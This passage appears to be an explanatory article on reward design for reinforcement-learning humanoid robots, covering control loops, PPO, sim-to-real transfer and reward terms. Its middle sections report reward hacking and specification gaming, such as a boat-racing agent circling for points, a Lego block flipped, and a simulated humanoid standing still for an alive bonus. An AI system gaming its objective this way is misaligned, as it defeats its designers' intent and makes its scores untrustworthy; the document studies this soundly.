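# Reward design for humanoid robots trained by reinforcement learning

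## How a humanoid robot learns to move by trial and error

A humanoid robot has two legs, a torso and usually two arms, in roughly human proportions, so that it can work in places built for people. Many of these robots now learn to walk, run and lift through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to collect a higher total. Engineers write the rule that computes the reward, called the reward function. Reward design is the work of writing that rule so that the behaviour they want earns the highest total.

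Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, taught a humanoid with twelve motorised joints, six in each leg, to walk, goose-step, run, jump and climb stairs. They treated each gait as a separate learning task but kept most of the training method the same. Their robot is a convenient example because much of that method is common to the whole field.

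### What the robot senses and what it commands

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learner takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the reward function returns a number. For a walking robot, the state includes the position and velocity of every limb, the friction under each foot and any recent push to the torso. The robot's sensors capture only part of the state, called the observation. Wu and colleagues use an observation of 50 numbers, covering the body's velocity and rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the torso, the speed and turning rate commanded by an operator, a clock signal for the phase of the stride, the angle and speed of each joint, and the previous action. Because a single observation gives little indication of how the motion is developing, the controller receives the latest 21 together, about 0.4 seconds of history.

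The policy is the learned controller that turns this history into an action. On this robot it is a neural network with three hidden layers. Judging by the layer sizes, it has about 700,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a language model. Fifty times a second, it outputs a target angle for each of the twelve joints, measured as an offset from a standing pose.

A simpler, fixed rule then converts each target into motor torque. Engineers call it a proportional-derivative controller:

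$$\tau = K_P\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_D\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's actual angle and $\dot{q}$ its speed, while the constants $K_P$ and $K_D$ set how hard the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists moving. The joint behaves like a spring with a damper attached. Wu and colleagues set the knee's stiffness for walking to 280 newton-metres per radian, so a gap of 0.1 radian (about six degrees) produces a pull of 28 newton-metres before damping. This inner loop runs 200 times a second in simulation and 500 times a second on the robot, so it keeps correcting each joint between policy decisions.

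Quite different robots use the same two-tier arrangement. *SENTINEL* (2025) runs the policy at 50 steps a second and the joint controller at 200 on the G1, a 29-joint humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) runs them at 50 and 1,000 on Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid from Agility Robotics.

### Return, discounting and the end of an episode

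A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, since a lunge that gains speed now may cause a fall half a second later. The algorithm therefore maximises the return, which adds up the rewards over an episode and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

In this formula $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one ($0.99^{50}$), and a reward ten seconds away counts less than 0.01 times as much.

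The discount factor thus determines how far ahead consequences matter. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for every step on its feet and nothing after a fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that never falls has a return of 100, and one that falls after a second has about 40. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the returns are about 33 and 26, so the fall reduces the return by less than a quarter instead of 60%. A higher discount factor is not always better for learning. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Amazon robotics researchers Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found 0.97 helpful for following speed commands and 0.99 helpful for the harder task of reproducing a recorded dance.

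An episode is one stretch of practice, from a starting pose to a reset. Some episodes end early because the robot meets a termination condition. Wu and colleagues stop an episode when the robot's body touches the ground, or when it tilts more than 0.8 radians (46 degrees) sideways or 1.0 radian (57 degrees) forwards or backwards. A robot that falls loses the rewards it would have received in the remaining time, which discourages falling if those rewards add up to more than zero.

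Other episodes end at a time limit, commonly 20 seconds. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) showed why training code should treat a time-out differently from a fall. A fall results from the robot's state and actions, but a time-out does not, and the robot cannot predict it because its observations include no clock. If the code scored a time-out like a fall, it would count the robot's future return as zero even when the robot was walking well. At a time-out, Rudin and colleagues instead add an estimate of the return the robot would have collected if the episode had continued.

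### The training loop

Early in training a policy falls over almost at once, and it needs far more practice than a physical robot could provide, so it trains in a physics simulator. Rudin and colleagues ran the physics, reward calculation and learning for thousands of simulated robots on one graphics processor. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty, whereas earlier work on rough terrain had needed between 12 and 120 hours. Researchers then applied the method to humanoids. Wu and colleagues simulate 4,096 copies of their robot, so each simulated second yields more than an hour of practice.

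Training alternates between collecting data and updating the policy. During collection, the policy stays fixed while every copy of the robot runs it for a short stretch. At this stage the policy outputs a probability distribution over joint targets, and each copy draws its targets at random from that distribution, so the robot tries different movements. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each copy ran for fewer than 25 steps, or half a second of simulated time.

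Most groups update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return expected from a given state. The update makes an action more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it led to less. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy, because data from the old policy are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently. The algorithm then discards the data and collects a new batch. Wu and colleagues repeat this cycle up to 40,000 times.

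The critic is used only during training, so engineers can give it information that a real robot could not measure. Wu and colleagues give the critic, but not the policy, the exact friction coefficient, the force of each push and a grid of terrain heights.

PPO is still the default, but Seo and colleagues trained walking policies much faster with algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Training took 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card for the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids, well under the time PPO needed in the same tests.

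### From the simulator to the robot

Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on the physical robot. It is difficult because every simulator has errors, for example in the grip of the floor, the strength of the motors or the delay between command and movement, and a policy can come to depend on them. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's physics during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions, hoping that the real robot falls within that range. Wu and colleagues randomise the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5, change the body's mass by between −2 and +5 kilograms, weaken the motors by up to 30% for walking, and shove the robot every ten seconds.

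The policy then runs on the real robot without retraining, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a single policy on thousands of simulated robots, each with its own physical parameters, and then running it on ten real robots with no adjustment. A policy can sometimes handle conditions outside its training range. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi of Boston Dynamics, reports that the company's Atlas humanoid practised lifting a fridge with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms) and then carried one of more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms). Both companies are describing their own successes, and neither gives failure rates.

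Zero-shot transfer still requires a lot of engineering. The robot of Wu and colleagues has no sensor for its own forward speed, so on the hardware they set those inputs to zero and rely on the history of other readings to compensate. Radosavovic and colleagues screened each policy in the manufacturer's more accurate simulator before running it on the robot. The first attempt on hardware often exposes an error in the simulation, so the team corrects the simulator and trains again. As recently as February 2025, Boston Dynamics counted the transfer to hardware among the most challenging parts of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues now describe the gap between simulation and hardware as very small for the newest Atlas, largely because the robot has only two types of actuator, which makes it easier to model.

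### Why engineers changed methods

Humanoid robotics relied on model-based control for about three decades, according to the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025). Engineers wrote equations for the robot's mechanics and computed its movements from them. One classic rule, which *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) summarises, keeps the centre of pressure within the area that the feet span. Another approach, model predictive control, repeatedly plans and optimises a short stretch of future motion. Bao, Humphreys and colleagues (2024) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Bipedal Locomotion* that such methods have predictive power and converge rapidly but often fall short in complex and uncertain conditions.

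Radosavovic and colleagues tested this directly on Digit by comparing their learned policy with the manufacturer's controller in the manufacturer's own simulator, with ten runs on each type of ground. Both handled slopes well. On steps, the manufacturer's controller tended to catch a foot and shut off, while the learned policy lifted the robot's legs higher and tried again, although its training had included no steps. The learned policy also did considerably better on loose planks. The comparison is small and comes from the learned policy's developers, who left the planks out of their hardware tests for fear of damaging the robot. Their outdoor trials, in which the robot walked for full days over a week without falling, are stronger evidence.

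By 2026 the method had spread well beyond universities. Figure, Amazon and Unitree all use it, and Unitree publishes training code for its robots as *unitree rl lab*. The RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025), on joint work with Boston Dynamics, reports that each Atlas manoeuvre took about 150 million simulator runs to train. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), from Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University, reports a 1.8-metre humanoid that averaged 7.14 metres per second over 100 metres. Its controller was trained with PPO, set joint targets 50 times a second and ran on the real robot without further training.

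### Why the reward matters most

Model-based control has kept one advantage over learned policies. A planner that optimises its motion as it goes can take on a new goal at any time, because the goal is one of its inputs. A learned policy can follow only the commands it trained with, which explains much of the attention that engineers give to rewards. *RGB* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this limit as a weakness of reinforcement learning and places a model-based optimiser on top of a finished policy, so that engineers can add objectives without retraining.

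The reward function is used only in simulation. The robot itself runs only the policy and its joint controllers, so training has to build what the engineers want into the policy's parameters. The randomisation ranges and termination conditions also reflect their intentions, but the reward is the main thing that favours one way of moving over another. Wu and colleagues produced five gaits with the same observations, network and general form of reward. Most of the difference between a walk and a goose-step comes from the joint pattern that the reward favours and the weights on its terms, which are the separate quantities it adds together, such as speed and balance.

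Training also determines behaviour that the reward does not specify. Radosavovic and colleagues did not specify arm swing in their reward, yet Digit swung each arm in time with the opposite leg, as people do. They suggest that a penalty on energy use may be the cause. The sprinting robot of Huang and colleagues leaned more than 25 degrees into corners, although it was rewarded for its direction of travel and had no reward term for posture. These unplanned behaviours were welcome, but PPO cannot distinguish them from unwelcome ones. When a policy scores highly but fails at the behaviour its designers intended, researchers call the result reward hacking.

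For this reason, engineers run a second loop of trial and error around the first, in which they train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Radosavovic and colleagues say they developed their reward this way, starting from studies of human walking. Faster simulation shortens each pass through this outer loop. Designs with more than twenty reward terms had been common, but Seo and colleagues at Amazon kept their walking reward to fewer than ten, partly so that they would have fewer weights to retune on each pass.

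## Intended behaviour, reward and score

The intended behaviour is everything the designers want from the robot, including what they never wrote down. A walking robot should match the commanded speed, but people also expect it to face forwards and to put its feet down without stamping. Engineers compare a trained robot's motion with the intended behaviour when they decide to change its reward. The reward is the number that the algorithm maximises during training. The score is the number by which people judge the finished policy, such as its error in following a speed command or its time over 100 metres. Designers sometimes use one number for both, and a policy can do well on either without behaving as intended.

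*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for writing rewards automatically. In one simple task, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions for this task, and the researchers trained a policy on each. Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so the researchers scored every policy by its success rate, which ranged from 0% to 89%.

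Two of the researchers also watched recordings from several sets of tasks and rated whether the robot had done the job. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the score on the arm tasks, but only 0.26 on simulated humanoid tasks, where a robot could earn a high walking score by hopping backwards. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the raters, since it is hard to judge the speed of a badly walking robot from video.

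### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a well-defined search. Their subject was animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an individual animal learns from inborn rewards, such as those for eating and drinking, that only stand in for it. Singh and colleagues therefore kept two quantities apart: the reward, from which the learner learns, and fitness, an outside measure of everything the learner does over its life. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

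$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\,F\big(h(A, R, E)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the learner, $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those the learner may face, $h(A,R,E)$ is the history that results when $A$ learns in $E$ from the reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. For a humanoid, $A$ is the training algorithm with its neural network, $E$ is a simulator with randomised physics, and $F$ measures how well the finished policy does what the engineers want. Researchers now call the problem of finding the reward that leads to the highest fitness the reward design problem. The most direct way to solve it is to train the learner on every candidate reward, measure the fitness each time and keep the best.

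The obvious choice for $R$ is $F$ itself. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Eating stopped hunger for one step, and the agent could not eat while thirsty. Drinking earned no fitness.

One experiment compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned fixed values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over agent lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry worked very poorly. The best reward function gave 1.0 or 0.5 when the agent was not hungry, -0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, and -0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some extra penalty of this kind for thirst, and the best results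 came when that penalty was about 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but they rewarded this so highly that fitness suffered.

Singh and colleagues used a learning rule that, given unlimited experience, finds the best policy for any reward. The thirst penalty helped because the agent's life was finite, and the penalty led it to water sooner than rewarding fitness alone would have. A reward is therefore not faulty just because it differs from the goal, and the best reward depends on the learner as well as the task.

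The formula takes $F$ as given. One line of code can compute $F$ in the grid world, but nobody has written a formula for walking well, so engineers use a benchmark score or judge by eye. If they then search for the reward that produces the highest score, the search ignores whatever the score leaves out.

### A definition of reward hacking

Since a reward may usefully differ from the goal, researchers needed a way to say when the difference does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. They imagine a true reward function, $R_1$, that captures everything the designers care about, and a proxy, $R_2$, on which the policy trains. $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the two reward functions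 are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Changing from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1, but the designers reward the robot only for cleaning the attic.

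| Rooms the robot cleans | Return under the proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Training on this proxy can replace a robot that cleans two rooms with one that cleans only one. The problem disappears if the designers reward both the attic and the bedroom and leave out only the kitchen, because then no choice of rooms beats another on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. As a rule of thumb, designers can leave out details that, taken together, matter no more than the least important detail they include.

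That reassurance no longer holds if the robot can act randomly. Under the same proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a policy that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

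Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The proxy and true returns are therefore both linear in these visit counts, so unless they rise in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that almost never randomise, because both sets leave room for small changes.

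For a finite list of policies, by contrast, at least one unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, which is why the robot that chose rooms had one. Humanoid policies resemble the earlier case more closely because they act partly at random during training. But the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, while joint angles vary continuously, so the theorem applies to robots only by analogy.

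Under the theorem's definition, a proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it ranks in the wrong order are ones that no training run would reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting which policies are possible or how hard the algorithm optimises, or by using methods that do not maximise a reward.

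Engineers usually want to know whether a particular reward has made a robot worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a humanoid could be the controller already in use. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy does. Under this definition, a proxy can rank two bad gaits in the wrong order without causing hacking, provided its best policy walks at least as well as the existing controller.

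### What reward hacking is not

Both definitions concern a policy that does well on its reward, but many failed policies do badly on it. A robot may learn to stand still because each early attempt at a step ended in a fall. It may learn nothing if it is rewarded only for completing a task and never completes it by chance. In both cases, the low return is a sign that learning has got stuck. Another policy, which may be the one the designers intended, would earn more from the same reward, but training failed to find it.

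Better algorithms can turn stalled learning into reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a strong algorithm finds intricate loopholes that a weak one may miss, so the weak one may stay closer to the intended behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers use to test algorithms. Improved optimisation led it to cartwheel, and it outdid earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

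A policy can also fail because the robot meets conditions it did not train on. If Wu and colleagues' robot slipped on wet ice, which has less grip than any floor in its training, the reward function would not be the cause, and it would give a low reward on the ice. Engineers can tell this kind of failure from reward hacking by running the policy again in the simulator where it trained. A policy that failed only because conditions were new will still behave as intended there, whereas one that hacks its reward will misbehave.

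Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designers intended, and they had collected about 60 examples by 2020. Such behaviour can be hard to distinguish from unexpected solutions that the designers welcome. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

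Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In both cases the algorithm found an unforeseen way to achieve its goal, and Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference is whether the designers, on seeing the result, still count it as what they wanted. Digit's arm swing, which Radosavovic and colleagues did not ask for, belongs at the same end as Move 37.

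### A boat race and two sprints

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in which an agent scored well but clearly did not behave as intended. Researchers trained the agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

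The boat-racing agent's learning had not stalled, and it was playing the game it had trained on. It earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return than a player who completes the course, so the case meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. It also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if human players serve as the reference. The reward and the score were the same number, because OpenAI had included the game's points in an internal benchmark of racing ability. Comparing the two therefore could not have exposed the failure, and somebody had to watch the boat to find it.

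Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, is a less clear case. On 23 August 2026, it won the small-group 400-metre final at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 45.66 seconds. It leaned forward and held its arms high in front of its face, and viewers compared it to a shy person hiding. According to Xinhua's *Tien Kung Omni wins 400m race with a viral "shy run"* (2026), the style came from reinforcement learning in simulation and nobody had programmed it. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the company, told Global Times (2026) that the engineers had first designed the gait around a human arm swing. Han said that swinging the arms fast loads the shoulder joints, which heat up and use more energy, so the robot could not keep going for the full 400 metres.

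Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the engineers intended. If they wanted a fast 400 metres on a robot that does not overheat, the raised arms are a solution they had not thought of but gladly accept. If they wanted the robot to run like a person, training did not achieve that. Neither account lists the reward's terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reward penalised unusual arm positions. Han's explanation is plausible, but he gave it after the win and reports no results for the same robot running with a human arm swing. The race time cannot settle the matter either, since it measures only speed.

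Another humanoid sprinter became famous that month for a crash while training for the same games. It ran at full speed, failed to slow down, hit a padded barrier and fell with sparks coming from its body. According to a Reuters video listing cited in OKDIARIO's *Graban en video como un robot corre a toda velocidad* (2026), the crash happened on 19 August and the robot was a Booster T2, but Reuters had not verified the footage. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies the robot as a Unitree H1.

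No source blames the crash on a reward that covered speed but not stopping. A writer for the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz joked that the builders had plainly not thought about stopping, but did not mention the reward. According to OKDIARIO, the footage does not show whether the controller, a sensor or a programmed command failed. The Romanian tabloid Fanatik reports that specialists blamed the braking algorithm, but it does not name them, so this is weak evidence. A crash caused by a bend unlike those in training would look much the same on video. Calling the crash reward hacking would require knowing the reward function and whether the same policy also ran into barriers in simulation while collecting a high return.

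The score in the official races does leave out what happens after the finish line. In a 100-metre race at the games, Tien Kung Ultra, from the same company as Omni, finished in 9.39 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Humanoid robots shatter Usain Bolt's 100m record* reports that it and the runner-up, Honor's Lightning, hit foam pads a few metres beyond the line. The clock had already stopped, so the collisions didn't affect either robot's time.

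## The reward for walking, term by term

A clock can judge a race, but an ordinary walk takes more than speed to describe. Engineers therefore build the reward for walking from several terms, most of which concern how the robot moves. At each step the training code computes every term $r_i$, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

A positive weight makes a term a reward, and a negative weight makes it a penalty. PPO uses only the total, so a policy can make up for a loss on one term with a gain on another.

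### Following the speed command

One term compares the robot's velocity with the velocity that the operator commands. It usually has this form:

$$r_{\text{vel}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded horizontal velocity and $v$ is the actual one. The term equals 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and a larger $\sigma$ makes it fall more slowly. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 metres per second, the term is 0.96 for an error of 0.1, 0.37 for an error of 0.5 and 0.02 for an error of 1. A similar term compares the commanded and actual turning rates.

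This term stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot overwhelm the other terms or become a large penalty when the robot follows the command badly. The drawback is that the curve is nearly flat when the error is very large or very small. If the command is 1.5 metres per second, a robot that speeds up from a standstill to 0.5 gains less than 0.02. A steady drift of 0.05 metres per second lowers the term by only 1%. Slow commands are also a problem, since a robot that ignores a command of 0.3 and stands still receives 0.70.

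A larger $\sigma$ helps a poor policy improve, while a smaller one rewards precision. Wu and colleagues get some of both benefits for joint angles by adding two curves, $e^{-4e^2}$ and $e^{-20e^2}$, where $e$ is the error in radians. At an error of half a radian, the wide curve still gives 0.37, while the narrow one gives less than 0.01. Close to the target, the narrow curve is steeper.

Without a velocity term, the robot would learn to stand, since standing avoids most penalties on movement. Even with one, robots often learn to stand before they learn to walk. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with a penalty proportional to its error in forward speed. It learned to stand still by about the 500th of 15,000 training rounds and only then began to walk.

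### Feet, posture and smoothness

The velocity term does not depend on how the legs produce the velocity. On a flat simulated floor, a robot can earn a high reward by shuffling with its soles barely off the ground, but it will then trip on the first raised edge it meets. Engineers discourage shuffling with a term for foot height or air time. An air-time term rewards the robot at each landing for the time the foot spent off the ground, which favours long strides over rapid tapping.

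Werner, Yang and Ames (2025), in *Architecture Is All You Need*, use foot height in their reward for the Unitree G1. They square the difference between the swinging foot's height and a target, then multiply it by a factor that grows with the foot's horizontal speed, so a foot at rest incurs no penalty. Their published formula for the total reward adds this term instead of subtracting it, so as written it would reward the robot for missing the target height. The plus sign is probably a mistake, but anyone who copied the formula would train on the wrong reward.

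Other terms apply once the foot is on the ground. Without a term for foot orientation, the robot may balance on its toes or heels, which gives it little support area. Werner and colleagues penalise feet in contact with the ground by $1 - e^{-25\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the feet's combined pitch in radians, so a tilt of six degrees already incurs 93% of the maximum penalty. They also penalise a planted foot for sliding and for sideways forces, which arise when a foot scuffs the floor or kicks the edge of a stair. Seo and colleagues penalise feet that point in different directions or cross, because a robot can trip over its own legs.

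None of the terms so far requires the legs to alternate. Werner and colleagues give each foot a clock that schedules ground contact for the first 55% of the stride, and the robot earns a point for each foot whose contact matches its clock. When the commanded speed is zero, the schedule has both feet on the ground, so the same term rewards standing.

Posture terms keep the torso upright, the hips at a set height and the joints near a default pose. Many body positions can produce the same forward speed, so a policy without these terms may learn a deep crouch, a lean or an odd arm position. Walking in a crouch can be stable, but it loads the knees.

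The action-rate term penalises the change between successive joint targets. Without it, a policy can output very different targets 50 times a second, which does no harm in simulation but makes real motors vibrate and heat up. Torque penalties discourage the robot from stamping or straining its joints against each other. A penalty on mechanical power (torque times joint speed) would miss some of this effort, because a motor holding a bent knee draws current but does no mechanical work.

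Most of these explanations are the designers' own reasons for including a term, and controlled tests are less common. When Fu and colleagues removed their energy penalty, every resulting policy tapped its feet at high frequency. They judged that the tapping could burn out the motors and would not transfer to a real robot.

### One published set of weights

Wu and colleagues published the weights for their 12-joint humanoid. Their walk and goose-step share most of their terms.

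| Term | Walking | Goose-stepping |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded horizontal velocity | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Commanded turning rate | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hip and knee angles close to a reference stride | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Knee angle alone | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| Upright torso | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Height of the body | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Height of the swinging foot | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Change in joint targets | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Joint speed | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
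| Torque, for each side | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The goose-step has further terms for straight legs (12.0), a lifted calf (8.0), alternating feet (6.0) and a kick (6.0). Wu and colleagues also penalise knee collisions, and for both gaits they include a reward for resembling recorded human motion.

The weights do not rank the terms by importance, because the terms have different units. A velocity term that peaks at 1 and has a weight of 5 can add at most 5 to the walking reward. The joint speed term has a weight of only −0.0001, but if it sums squared speeds, as such terms commonly do, twelve joints turning at 5 radians per second reduce the reward by 0.03 a step, and the same joints turning at 20 radians per second reduce it by 0.48. The penalty therefore barely affects a calm walk but heavily penalizes the wild movements of early training.

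### When falling pays

Penalties that bite hardest in early training can teach a robot to fall over. Suppose that a beginner's terms sum to −0.3 a step, because it earns little for following commands and loses more through its jerky movements. If it stays up, its return with a discount factor of 0.99 is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^k \times (-0.3) = \frac{-0.3}{1 - 0.99} = -30.$$

If the robot falls after half a second, or 25 steps, the return is about −6.7. If it falls on the very first step, the return is −0.3. Falling at once gives a higher return than falling later or staying up, so PPO will make the actions that lead to it more probable. Lowering the discount factor to 0.97 does not help, because the return for staying up is then −10 instead of −30, which is still worse than falling.

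If a policy learns to fall immediately even though a good walk would earn a positive total, learning has got stuck, because walking still earns more reward than falling. If even a good walk totals less than zero, the reward function itself ranks an immediate fall highest.

The usual fix is an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. A bonus of 0.5 raises the reward per step from −0.3 to +0.2 and the return for staying up to +20. Any bonus above 0.3 would make staying up more rewarding than falling. Engineers can penalise the fall instead, but in this example the penalty would have to be nearly 30 points, about a hundred times what the robot loses in a single step.

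Other reward terms can serve the same purpose as an alive bonus. Wu and colleagues list no alive bonus, but their robot receives rewards for an upright torso and for body height, which it loses if it falls. Fu and colleagues set their alive bonus at 20 times the target speed and subtract 20 points for each metre per second the robot is below that speed. A robot that stands still therefore receives zero reward, apart from the penalty for the energy it uses, and any forward speed makes the total positive.

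Another common fix is to replace any negative total reward with zero. *legged_gym*, the training code that Rudin and colleagues released, has a setting for this. The robot then loses no reward by staying up, and even slight success at following the command makes staying up worthwhile.

However, clipping the total reward at zero has side effects. Totals of −0.3 and −3 both become zero, so a policy in that range learns nothing from the penalties. Clipping can also change which gait scores best. For example, a steady gait that earns 0.2 on every step has a higher average than a jerky one that alternates between 1.0 and −0.8, which averages 0.1. After clipping, the jerky gait averages 0.5, while the steady one still averages 0.2.

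Seo and colleagues use an alive bonus and start training with light penalties. The code raises the penalty weights as the robot stays up for longer, so the robot can learn to balance before it has to move smoothly.

### When standing still pays

A generous alive bonus creates the opposite problem. The Gym Humanoid is a simulated figure with 17 motorised joints, which researchers have long used to compare learning algorithms. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for the current version, describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling. The reward at each step is

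$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - c,$$

where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $a$ is the list of 17 joint torques and $c$ is a penalty on contact forces, normally small. The robot receives the 5 points as long as its torso is between one and two metres high. Each torque lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the torque penalty can never exceed 0.27 a step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

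A robot that stands still for the whole episode collects nearly 5,000 points. Walking at 1 metre per second adds 1,250, so standing still earns about 80% of the walker's total. Walking also risks a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth about 500, and trying to walk at 1 metre per second is worth less if the chance of falling exceeds 0.25% per time step, or one fall every six seconds on average. Robots fall far more often early in training, so almost any attempt to walk then lowers the return.

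Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran into this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method makes small random changes to the parameters of a policy that always responds to the same state with the same action, then moves the parameters in the directions that raised the reward. With the bonus in place, the search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The researchers therefore subtracted the bonus during training and added it back only to score the finished policies. Their best humanoid policies then averaged over 11,500 points, which they called the highest in the literature. With the current constants, that score corresponds to a speed of more than 5 metres per second, and a standing robot would get less than half of it.

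Mania and colleagues suspected that the designers had included the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, as PPO's do during training. Such policies keep moving whether or not movement is rewarded, so a bonus that helps PPO can leave other algorithms stuck.

The bonus also distorted the benchmark, because researchers commonly count the task as learned when the total reward passes a threshold. One group chose 2,500, which is half of what a robot gets for standing still, and another chose 5,280. Mania and colleagues pointed out that a robot can pass 5,000 by standing for the whole episode and toppling forwards at the end, so they used 6,000 instead. Some policies with high scores still did not walk properly. When Mania and colleagues repeated training with 100 different random starting points, some slower runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards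 or moved in a swirl.

### Long rewards and short ones

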